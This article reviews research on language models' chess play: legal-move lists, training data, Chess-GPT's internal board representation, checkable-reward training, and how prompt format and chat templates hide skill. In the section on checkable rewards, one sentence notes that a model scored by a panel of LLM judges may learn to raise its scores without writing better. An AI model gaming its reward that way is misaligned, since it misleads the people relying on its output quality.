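With only `make_move` left, o4-mini rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, which is more than chance would plausibly produce. This change cut the number of commands from three to one but left the legal chess moves the same. It also put information in the prompt that the model previously had to fetch. Switching the board to FEN while keeping all three commands helped almost as much, so the gain may reflect easier access to the position as much as the smaller number of commands. The three best versions in the table all scored between 93% and 97%, so these games leave little room to tell them apart. Grok 3 Mini's gain of ten points could be luck.

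In the last row, the models played without the list of legal moves and with the board in FEN, so the appendix to LLM CHESS names the FEN harness as the proper baseline. Against that baseline, both models got worse, Grok 3 Mini by 26.6 points and o4-mini by 8.3, though the second drop is small enough to be chance. These results suggest that Grok 3 Mini depended heavily on the list and o4-mini could mostly manage without it. In its main text, LLM CHESS compares the row with the standard harness instead and reports opposite effects. Grok 3 Mini still got much worse, but o4-mini improved from 73.3% to 86.7%, as if it did better relying on its own reasoning.

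### What a list of legal moves changes

A model's chance of playing a good move is the product of two probabilities:

P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, given that it is legal)

Listing the legal moves in the prompt should raise the first. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report data on both in *ChessArena*. They gave models 1,000 positions from games between models, once with the legal moves in the prompt and once without. A top move is one of the three that Stockfish rated highest. The table gives percentages of all positions, and an illegal answer counts as a miss.

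| Player | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top move, no list | Top move, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 96.2 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 99.6 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| o3 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Random player | – | 100 | – | 14.8 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, shows the effect most clearly. When given a list of legal moves, it went from almost never naming a legal move to almost always naming one. Its share of top moves rose sixfold, but only to the level of random choice.

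o3 hardly needed the list. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a legal move, it was a top move 27% of the time without the list (18.2/68.4) and 26% of the time with it (26.1/99.6), so all of its improvement came from making more legal moves. The list kept GPT-4.1 from making illegal moves in a quarter of the positions, but the model found no more top moves than before, and the share of top moves among its legal moves fell from 41% to 27%. Part of that fall may be because the positions where GPT-4.1 found a legal move without the list were easier. A list may also encourage a model to pick an entry quickly instead of analysing the board.

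A list of legal moves in the prompt is weaker than a mask, because the model can ignore it. Even with the list, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small coding model, gave a legal move in only 59.3% of positions. The list also made little difference to some models' results in complete games. On ChessArena's rating scale, GPT-4.1 scored 1686 with the list and 1623 without it, with overlapping margins of error. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, scored 1483 with the list, slightly below the random player's 1524.

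Researchers who want playable chess from weaker models nevertheless tend to include a list of legal moves in the prompt. The six best prompts that *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) found for Pythia and Llama, two families of open models, all contained one. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) attributes to the benchmark ChessBench.ai a finding that a list raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This figure is best treated as unconfirmed, because it comes second hand from a summary that another Claude model wrote, and the post gives neither the version of Opus nor the number of positions. ChessArena's results, which were published with their methods, also suggest that a list helps.

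The list also matters while a model is learning. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to train small open models on chess puzzles. When they left the legal moves out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B learned nothing useful. This is expected because reinforcement learning strengthens successful moves that a model already makes occasionally, and a model that rarely names a legal move has almost no successes to strengthen. Their training gave each position eight attempts, so even random picks from a list of 30 legal moves would include the single right answer at least once in about 24% of positions.

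Even with the list, two of the three models failed to learn when the reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The researchers also gave the untrained models a position and up to five further moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the models answered correctly even once. The list gave these models the possible moves, but they still could not work out how those moves changed the board.

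### Legal play without winning

A model can stay within a small set of legal actions and still play chess badly. In LLM CHESS, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. It could ask for the legal moves at every turn and lost no games to instruction errors, but it won only one game, drew 27 and lost two. In a larger set of 71 games, it had three wins, six losses and 62 draws, all of them caused by the limit of 100 moves a side. A random opponent often leaves pieces open to capture, so GPT-4o had many chances to win but rarely turned them into checkmate. Its score of 47.9% in the larger set is about what a second random player would get.

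GPT-4, which had made an illegal move in about a third of its games for Acher, did no better. In LLM CHESS it completed all 33 of its games, with 30 draws, three losses and no wins. Access to the legal moves fixed its problem with illegal moves, but it played far below the rating of about 1300 that Acher had estimated for it. Acher had given GPT-4 the moves of the game so far, whereas LLM CHESS gave it a board and a set of commands.

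The quality of individual moves follows a similar pattern. GPT-4.1-mini found Stockfish's best move on 4.1% of its turns, while a random choice among 30 moves would find it about 3% of the time. It blundered on 31.3% of its turns. LLM CHESS defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting found the best move on 19.5% of its turns and blundered on 4.2%.

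Some models have the opposite problem, and help with the protocol can raise their scores considerably. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% against the random player, largely because it lost more than half its games to instruction errors. Kolasani and colleagues combined it with two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. All three proposed an action, and a GPT-4.1 model, which follows instructions well, wrote the final one. The score rose to 62.9%, and every game ran to a proper end. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 41.9% to 78.9% in the same arrangement. When GPT-4.1-mini filled all the roles, every game again ran to a proper end but it won none of them, so better compliance raised the score only when one of the models could already play.

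A short list of legal moves keeps models from losing through illegal moves, which reveals chess skill in models that were losing for that reason. It can't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outplayed GPT-4, because both models had the same legal moves to choose from. Language models also play badly at some games with far fewer legal moves than chess. The differences between models must come from what they learned in training and how well the prompt draws on it.

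## How training data and checkable rewards shape what a model can play

### Chess games in GPT-4's training data

Companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on, but OpenAI has described some of GPT-4's chess data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on training strong models with answers from weaker ones, uses chess puzzles as a test. According to an appendix, GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in PGN format, limited to games whose players were rated 1800 or higher. The researchers add that these games record the moves people played, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move.

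The filter matters because a model trained to predict text tends to produce moves typical of its training data. Leaving out weak players makes the typical move stronger, even if the training never rewards a win.

The cut-off of 1800 is close to the rating of 1750 to 1800 that early testers measured for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but this is weak evidence of a link. The researchers don't say which rating scale they used, and their disclosure covers GPT-4, not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison suggested in November 2024 that the filtered games explained why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess. This is plausible, but it assumes that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from similar games and that other companies had nothing comparable. No company has confirmed either point.

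Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a similar account in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. He said people had noticed a large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had taken it for general progress, but he thought it happened because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a fuller transcript of the talk, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he says he saw this on the internet. He may have been recalling the 2023 appendix, in which case the claim has only one source.

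His account fits the chat models, since GPT-4 made illegal moves in far fewer of Acher's games than gpt-3.5-turbo did. But it doesn't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played better than GPT-4 despite having the older model's name. If training data explains how well both models play chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct must have had plenty of chess data too, and something else must have held GPT-4 back.

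### How little a chess model needs

Very small models can learn chess from game records alone. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) trained two Chess-GPT models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as PGN text. He gave them no rules, no board and no reward for winning. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that a 50-million-parameter model reached 1300 Elo within a day of training and 1500 after a few more days. Karvonen concluded that a few million games are enough to teach a language model to play, so there was nothing magical about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's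 chess ability.

Karvonen checked 100 of the models' games against the training data, and every one had become unique by the tenth turn, so the models were not reciting games. He also looked for a record of the board inside the network using *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that predict a fact, such as which piece stands on e4, from the network's internal values. His best probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. If the errors were independent, the probes would get all 64 squares right about 77% of the time (0.996^64 ≈ 0.77).

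A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also edited the model's internal record of the board. He removed a piece that the model was about to move, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the model uses the record to choose its moves, its next moves should be legal on a board without that piece. They were legal on that board 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Training the model to predict the next character had therefore produced a record of the position that the model uses to choose moves.

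*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) shows how much further a small network can go with better data. The team took 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a position in FEN and one candidate move, and estimates the chance of winning. To choose a move, the software runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. Unlike an ordinary engine, the network does not try out sequences of moves.

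| Model | Parameters | Training data | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT, larger version | 50 million | 16 million games as played | about 1300 to 1500 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, smallest | 9 million | 10 million games, every legal move scored | 2054 against bots |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | 270 million | the same | 2299 against bots, 2895 against people |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1755 against bots |

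Every row except the first gives a Lichess rating in blitz, a fast form of chess. The network's rating of 2895 against humans is at grandmaster level, but its rating against bots is almost 600 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games while bots play on, because bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale.

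The network also had help. When its five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, the software used Stockfish to finish the game, because the network tended to switch between ways of winning without completing one. The software also supplied the legal moves, and the method fails completely without them. When Ruoss and colleagues let a network of this kind choose from all 1,968 moves that the notation can express, its choice was legal in 0.5% of test positions. Its training data contained no illegal moves, so its estimates for them were meaningless. This is an extreme case of the problem with masking, which is that a system can play like a grandmaster without having learned which moves are legal.

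The kind of data matters at least as much as the size of the network. The 9-million-parameter network plays much better than Chess-GPT, although it is less than a fifth of the size. To test one reason for this, Ruoss and colleagues trained another 9-million-parameter network to predict only Stockfish's best move. It was 492 Elo points weaker than one trained on scores for every move from the same games, and still about 250 points weaker when both had the same number of examples. Unlike a single best move, a list of scores shows how bad the alternatives are. An ordinary language model learns from even poorer data, because a PGN file gives one move per position and that move may be a mistake.

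### A sliding puzzle learned as a language

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a model on the 15 puzzle, a game simple enough to show what this kind of learning produces. The puzzle is a four-by-four frame with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sentence in an invented language. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, one square at a time. Each later token is the number of the tile that slides into the gap, and a full stop marks the end. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: fifteen numbers, the gap and the full stop. He generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve each one, and trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in these sentences.

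Before training, the model mostly named tiles that could not move. After training, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 new boards, and it reproduced the program's exact solution for 2,996, solved two by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the training set covered only about one in ten million of the puzzle's 16!/2 (about 10.5 trillion) possible arrangements.

Then he gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then named a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

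Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. In a million random boards, the expected number of such easy ones is

1,000,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.33

and the chance of having none at all is e^(−0.33), or about 72%. The model had probably never seen a sentence that began with an easy board.

The model had seen easy boards, though. Every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end, so the model had met such boards a million times, but always after a long series of earlier moves. It had not seen sentences that began with the puzzle nearly solved and ended almost immediately. Human learners, by contrast, master easy puzzles before hard ones. The model had learned to continue sentences of a certain kind, which happens to solve the puzzle on nearly every random board.

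### Skill and familiarity in chess

A chess model could depend on familiar text in the same way, and ordinary games would not reveal this. Researchers therefore test models on chess that differs from the games in their training data.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests whether models rely on familiar chess openings by changing the rules. It asks them whether a short opening is legal, first in normal chess and then in a variant where the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. The opening 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5 is legal in normal chess but not in the variant, because White's bishops start on b1 and g1, where their own pawns block them. A model that relies on familiarity with common openings will wrongly call it legal. A control question about where the bishops now start checks whether the model understood the change. Across the paper's tasks, which also include arithmetic and programming,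 models generally did worse on the altered versions than on the standard ones.

Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter network on Fischer random chess, which keeps the rules of movement but shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. The network's rating was 2054 in normal chess and 1539 in this variant. On a single scale, a player rated 1539 would score about 5% against one rated 2054. But the opponents in the two kinds of chess may not have been equally strong, so the real loss is uncertain. A rating of 1539 is still respectable, which suggests that much of the network's skill carried over.

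Karvonen kept the normal starting position and began each game with 20 random moves. His larger model's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. One possible reason is that the model had learned to estimate the players' strength, so after 20 random moves it predicted that more bad moves would follow.

He tested this by recording the network's internal values during 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones. He then subtracted the weak-game average from the strong-game average to get a *skill vector*, a direction in the network that corresponds to stronger play. Adding this vector to the network raised its win rate after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering about half of what it had lost. From the normal starting position, the same change added less than three percentage points.

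Carlini's puzzle test left open whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse after an absurd sequence of moves because it was imitating beginners or because it had lost track of the pieces. In Chess-GPT, imitation accounts for a good part of a similar drop in performance. Some of the rest may reflect bad positions, because 20 random moves can leave a player losing before normal play begins. The Chess-GPT result may not apply fully to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because its training data included fewer weak players to imitate if it had the same chess filter as GPT-4's.

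A clearer case of dependence on the text involves the plus sign that PGN puts after a move giving check, which is an attack on the opponent's king. The sign is redundant because the position already shows the attack. But the next move must deal with the check, so missing it leads to illegal moves. In a five-day project, Kutasov and Steinberg studied how Chess-GPT represents check and found that the smaller version relied heavily on the plus sign. Yusuf's *Checking out models* describes a follow-up by four participants in a research boot camp. The model's replies to check were legal 99.3% of the time with the sign and 57.6% of the time without it.

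Yusuf concludes that without the sign, the model does not detect that it is in check. Training to predict moves could also explain the result, because in all 16 million training games, a move without a plus sign did not give check. Removing the sign therefore gave the model false evidence that the king was safe. Under either explanation, the model had a nearly complete record of where the pieces stood but did not reliably use it to work out whether the king was under attack.

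Further training largely fixed this. After the team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 games without plus signs, its replies to check were legal 92.2% of the time without the sign and 97.9% with it. Those 10,000 games were less than 0.1% of the number in the original training, so the network probably already had most of what it needed. Fine-tuning on games without "x", the PGN sign for a capture, lowered the share of legal moves to below 50%. Yusuf suggests that the capture sign may matter more than the plus sign to how the model reads a move, or that the training set-up was unsuitable.

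These tests show that Chess-GPT follows the position well enough to play new games, which it could not do from memorised games alone, but its skill depends on details of the text that a human player would ignore.

### Learning from checkable rewards

Game records teach a model to imitate players, and reinforcement learning can teach it to win. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one. How far training raises or lowers the probability of an attempt depends on how its score compares with the others:

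advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a chess puzzle, and the reward is 1 for the solution and 0 for anything else. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

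If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success and one failure is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This is 94% for p = 0.3 and about 8% for p = 0.01, so reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model can already do. Data is one of the most important sources of that ability.

Karpathy attributes the uneven abilities of language models to this kind of training. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that a task must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt) to suit such training.

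Chess meets all three, since a program can set up a new game instantly, run thousands at once and read the results. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with a set of tests work almost as well. Conversation fails at least two of them. A developer can replay the text of a conversation, but the person would have to forget the first version to react fairly to a second. People also respond more slowly than software, and no program can determine whether a reply was tactful or told the user what they needed to know.

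In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. ChatGPT's voice mode stumbled over very simple questions, while the company's best coding agent could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. He attributes the coding agent's progress partly to rewards that a program can check. The comparison exaggerates the effect of those rewards because the two products ran on different models. Willison notes that voice mode used a GPT-4o-era model, and Karpathy called voice mode somewhat neglected.

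A better example is programming, where the same model is good at the parts of a task that tests can check and worse at the rest. Karpathy says the code he gets from agents works but is often bloated, repetitive and fragile. When he asked models to simplify a small program as far as possible, they could not do it. He thinks this is because training has no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one.

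Karpathy expects that developers can make almost everything checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge a piece of writing. Such a reward is less reliable than a reward for checkmate, because the model may learn to get higher scores from the judges without writing better.

### What rewards have done for chess

Checkable rewards cannot be the main reason that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well in 2023. The model behaved like one that imitates game records, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became a major stage of training in 2025, according to Karpathy's review of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such rewards better explain the play of later reasoning models, which improves when they write out an analysis first. Karpathy says that training on mathematics and code puzzles produces strategies such as breaking a problem into steps,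 and models may use the same strategies in chess even if their training included no chess games.

Training language models on chess directly has had mixed results. Rewarding a model for winning is crude because every move in the game gets the same credit, including blunders that the opponent failed to punish. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by training on single positions. They also tried having a separate network, trained on chess, score each move, so that a decent move earned more than a terrible one. This often worked better than rewarding only the correct solution, but all their models stopped improving far below expert level. They concluded that the models had learned too little about chess in pre-training for reinforcement learning to compensate. In support of this, they had found that before this training the models could not give the position that followed from a few moves.

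ChessArena reports a more encouraging result. Without a list of legal moves, Qwen3-8B had rarely named one, but after Liu and colleagues trained it further on chess, it played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. Its earlier failure was therefore not due to its size. But those larger models were weak players by human standards, so the result does not contradict the limit that Hwang and colleagues found.

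If games suit this training so well, it may seem strange that many strong coding models of 2025 and 2026 play chess badly. Karpathy's answer is that a task must be checkable and a company must also care about it. Companies build training environments for valuable work such as programming, and leave out many others that would be just as easy to build. The written summary of his talk puts this as a rough formula:

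capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

A language model wrote that summary, and Karpathy read it before posting it. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities, so the formula can't produce a prediction. Because it multiplies them, it implies that a model will not be unusually good at a task if any one factor is close to zero. Chess in 2023 fits this poorly, because playing chess has almost no economic value to an AI company, yet gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better at it than at most things.

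The "companies care" explanation can also fit any result, because good play can be credited to the developer training the model on chess and bad play blamed on the developer leaving chess out. It can be tested only with separate evidence about the training, such as OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-4.

### When plenty of chess data is not enough

One objection to explanations based on data is that most language models still played chess terribly in 2024, even though billions of games are available online and large models have probably seen a great many of them. Even GPT-4, whose training data certainly included well-chosen games, never beat the random player in LLM CHESS. There are three possible replies, some more convincing than others.

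First, chess may have been too small a share of the training data. At 300 tokens a game, all 16 million games that Karvonen used would come to 4.8 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of a training set of 10 trillion. Since training reduces the average error over all tokens, even a large improvement in chess would barely affect that average. However, 16 million games were enough for a network of 50 million parameters, and large language models have vastly more capacity. A small share can hold a model back only if other material competes with chess for that capacity. In OpenAI's 2023 paper, larger GPT-4-type base models solved more chess puzzles without any further training, which is some sign of such competition.

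The number of games can also be misleading, because many of them repeat the same openings. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network on positions as often as they occur in real games and another on each distinct position equally often. The network trained on real-game frequencies solved 49.9% of their test puzzles, and the other solved 83.3%. A company could therefore have a large chess collection that teaches its model little beyond the first dozen moves. Pinhata describes Kimi k2 as playing well in known openings and badly afterwards, which fits this pattern.

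The second reply is that unfiltered games teach a model to play like an average player, or a poor one. Chess-GPT is good evidence that this can happen. When Karvonen subtracted the skill vector instead of adding it, the larger model's wins against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 11.9%, although more than 98% of its moves were still legal. The training games were the same in both cases, but the model was now imitating weaker players. A model trained on unfiltered games may likewise be capable of better chess than it plays. The lack of filtering can't explain the weakest models, though, because an average Lichess player easily beats an opponent that moves at random, and a model that imitated such a player faithfully would too.

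The third reply, about notation, is that a model learns chess from one kind of text and a test may present it in another. The examples of the pre-training format that OpenAI's researchers give repeat the move number before Black's move, as in "1. d4 1... Nf6". LLM CHESS gave GPT-4 no record of the moves. Deleting one redundant character made over 40% of Chess-GPT's responses to check illegal, so a complete change of format could plausibly do much more damage.

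For GPT-4, notation is the most promising of the three. The chess games in its training data were filtered, and there were very many of them if Karpathy is right. OpenAI's researchers also found that GPT-4-type base models did well on chess puzzles when the prompt followed the pre-training format. Some did better without further training than after fine-tuning on answers from a much weaker model. Those base models were skilled at chess before any chat training, so the public GPT-4's poor play must owe much to its later training, the way people prompted it, or both.

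## How prompt format and chat training hide or reveal chess skill

Researchers have tested whether chat training or prompting held back models such as GPT-4 by changing only how the prompt presents the game.

### One position in three formats

After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, Black's most common reply is Nc6. A researcher can present this position to a language model in at least three ways.

| Format | What the model receives |
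|---|---|
| PGN text to continue | A header with names and ratings, then `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` |
| One block in a chat | An instruction to suggest a move, then one user message containing `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` |
| Alternating chat turns | An instruction to play, then `e4` from the user, `e5` from the assistant and `Nf3` from the user, each as a separate message |

Carlini used the first format, in which the model continues a partial game record. Models learn to do exactly this kind of task in pre-training. If a record stops after White's second move, the next text almost has to be a move by Black.

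A chat model also continues a single text, but one built from a list of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes the *chat template*, the code that joins these messages into one long string. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Every stage of post-training uses this layout.

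With alternating turns, the model has more to work out before it can choose a move. It must infer from the instruction that the user wants only a move, and it must collect the earlier moves from separate messages, which have markers between them and usually lack move numbers. The chess problem is unchanged, because a legal list of moves leads to exactly one position however it is laid out. A person who can follow the game in one format can follow it in the others with a little practice.

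Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. In the first survey of November 2024, dynomight noticed that the open models played much worse when the prompt ended in a space after the move number. This is probably because many models' tokens include the space before a word, so a prompt that already ends in a space forces a split that seldom occurs in training.

Prompt format had a large effect on ChatGPT's chess in 2023. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compares an ordinary conversational prompt with one in which the user pastes the whole game so far into every message. With the conversational prompt, the GPT-3.5 version could not find a legal move by move 8 in one game and by move 14 in another. With the full record, it checkmated Stockfish's lowest level on move 22, and against the next two levels it lasted until moves 33 and 20 before trying an illegal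 move. Format mattered much less for GPT-4, which could play legally for a long time with either prompt. There were only a handful of games, and the opponents were not always the same, but the contrast for GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be luck.

### Worked examples and repeating the game

In a follow-up to the November 2024 survey, dynomight tried many ways of prompting GPT-4o. By Willison's account, two changes helped most:

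- Three worked examples, each showing an input with valid chess moves and the output expected for it.
- Having the model write out all the moves so far before it gave its own, which dynomight called "regurgitation".

With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison calls the boost from the examples huge but gives no figures for either change, so it isn't clear which helped more. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which Willison found less convincing than the prompting results. Listing the legal moves in the prompt made the play worse. This fits the ChessArena finding that GPT-4.1's legal moves were of lower average quality when it had such a list.

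Copying out the game helps even though the moves are already in the prompt, possibly because it gives the model more steps in which to work out where the pieces are. Another possible reason is that it restores the familiar format. Once the assistant's reply contains "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", the next thing to write is the continuation of a game record, as in a completion task, and the chat markers are some distance back. The examples might work in a similar way, by making it clear that the reply should be a move from a serious game.

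If the second reason is right, examples should help less where there is no familiar game record to restore. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) tested roughly this case. It ran six automatic methods for improving prompts on eight models, which had to solve Lichess puzzles from a FEN string and the legal moves, with no game record. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, solved 5.8% of the puzzles with the plain prompt and 5.0% with examples added. No method improved its score significantly. The comparison is loose, since the model is weaker and a puzzle demands the one best move, but the result shows that adding examples does not always help.

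Prompt changes did help one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, whose score rose from 26.3% to 33.9% with the best method. The two methods that only added examples produced most of that gain, reaching 32.4% and 33.2%. Rewriting only the instructions gave 29.1%, which was not distinguishable from no change. The better prompt had no clear effect on play, however. In short games against Stockfish, Flash Lite's average loss per move went from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, a difference well within the noise.

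### Fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo in two formats

If a chat model has chess skill but fails to use it in an awkward format, some training in that format should bring the skill out. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post from a training programme for AI alignment researchers, tested this on gpt-3.5-turbo. The positions came from about 6,000 slow games between people on Lichess, 500 between versions of Stockfish and 300 by OpenAI's models. The model received each game up to a random point and had to give the next move.

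One group of prompts put the moves so far into a single user message, and another split them into alternating user and assistant messages. Before any fine-tuning, leaving out a request to play at 2000 Elo made very little difference, but a closing reminder to answer in algebraic notation without commentary helped a great deal. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move, the best led to an illegal move about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%.

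Adding sample outputs hurt performance, but this does not necessarily contradict dynomight's result, because dynomight's examples paired an input with its answer. These samples were three bare strings with no positions attached, and one of them, "aRxd3#", is not correct notation.

The researcher then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt using *best-of-N fine-tuning*, in which the model proposes several moves for each position and trains on the best of them. Afterwards, the single-block versions had almost identical illegal-move rates, so the wording had largely stopped mattering. The alternating-turn versions clustered separately, with clearly more illegal moves. The single-block versions also tended to choose the same moves. The alternating-turn versions agreed with them less often than the single-block prompts had agreed with one another before any fine-tuning, which suggests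 that the training had not led both groups to play the same way.

None of the fine-tuned models matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves in about 0.25% of positions as Black and 0.1% as White. A model that makes illegal moves 5% of the time has about a 13% chance of playing 40 moves without one, compared with about 90% for a model that makes them 0.25% of the time.

With the best prompts, however, the chat model's legal moves were indistinguishable in quality from the completion model's. The post measures quality by *regret*, which is how much worse Stockfish rates the position after the model's move than after Stockfish's own move. This comparison favors the chat model, because it excludes every position where any of the compared models moved illegally, and those are likely to be the hard ones. Still, a model that had lost its chess skill would be unlikely to choose moves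 this good, even in easy positions.

The post was originally titled "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation". A reader replied that this claim was too broad for evidence from one model and one game. The reader argued that gpt-3.5-turbo had probably been trained on an enormous number of games in exactly this notation, so another layout might handicap it as writing in base64 encoding handicaps GPT-4. The post now has the narrower title the reader proposed.

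The reply also raised questions about how many moves the model proposed per position, how many positions it was fine-tuned on, and whether there was more than one run for each prompt. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also adjust only a small part of the network. Too little training could have left the alternating-turn versions weaker than they might have been. The result is solid evidence that a modest amount of fine-tuning did not overcome a bad format for this model. It is unknown whether a large amount would have, or whether other skills behave this way.

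### Three hypotheses about chat training

When Slatton (2023) announced that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess, he corrected his earlier verdict that GPT could not, and attributed the chat models' failure to their training from human feedback. This could mean that the training destroyed the skill, or only that the skill no longer shows in chat. It is also possible that chat training was not the cause and the models had learned different amounts of chess to begin with. These three explanations make different predictions.

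| Hypothesis | Chat model in a better format | Base and chat versions of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat training destroys the skill | Still plays badly | The base version is much better in any format |
| The skill survives, but the format fails to bring it out | Improves sharply | Similar, if each gets a format that suits it |
| The models differed in chess data from the start | Stays weak if it saw little chess | Similar, and both weak if the base model saw little chess |

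The explanations also predict different results from fine-tuning. A model that has the skill but can't access it should need only a little chess data to recover it, far less than a model that lost the skill or never learned it.

GPT-4o's improvement is the best evidence that chat training didn't destroy its chess skill. Three examples and an instruction to repeat the moves cannot teach a model chess, so most of the skill must have been in the network already. Chat training could still have done partial damage. GPT-4o's base model might play far better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in which case even the best chat prompt would recover only part of the skill that chat training removed. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not released that base model.

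The fine-tuning study fits the second hypothesis on the quality of legal moves but is less clear on legality. Chat training may have damaged the chat model's chess skill, causing its remaining illegal moves. But the chat markers could also have caused them, because every prompt in the study used the chat format, including the single-block ones. The post doesn't rule out either explanation. It is also uncertain whether gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had the same base model or the same chess data, despite their similar names.

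The third hypothesis is weak on its own for GPT-4, because OpenAI's base models of that type were already good at chess puzzles. It is a much stronger explanation of why other companies' models played so badly. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* by dynomight notes that the base and chat versions of those models hardly differed, as one would expect if neither had learned much chess. A commenter in the same discussion guesses that chess makes up 1 to 4% of OpenAI's training documents, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

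The same comparison is only weak evidence that chat training does no harm, since nearly all of these models lost. Another commenter objected that dynomight had also given the base models an instruction, when base models should be tested with text to continue. A base model with chess skill might have played as badly with that prompt as GPT-4o did.

In a later comparison within one open model family, Hwang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B Instruct kept to the required answer format better than Qwen2.5-7B Base and also scored higher on their chess measures. It stayed ahead when they trained both with reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence against the idea that chat training regularly destroys chess skill, because neither model had much skill to lose and the prompts were instructions, which suit an Instruct model.

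The evidence supports the view that a poor match between prompt format and training hid a good deal of chess skill in OpenAI's chat models. Most other models had little chess skill, and the simplest explanation is a lack of chess data. The least likely of the three explanations is that chat training destroyed the skill outright, although it may have done some lasting damage.

### Switching the chat template off

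With an open model, a researcher can give the chat-trained network the same words with and without the chat template. The weights stay the same, so any difference in performance comes from the format. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this method to study how models talk about themselves, and lists earlier work that used it for other questions. In one such study, Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) found that the template affects how much a model relies on retrieved documents in its prompt.

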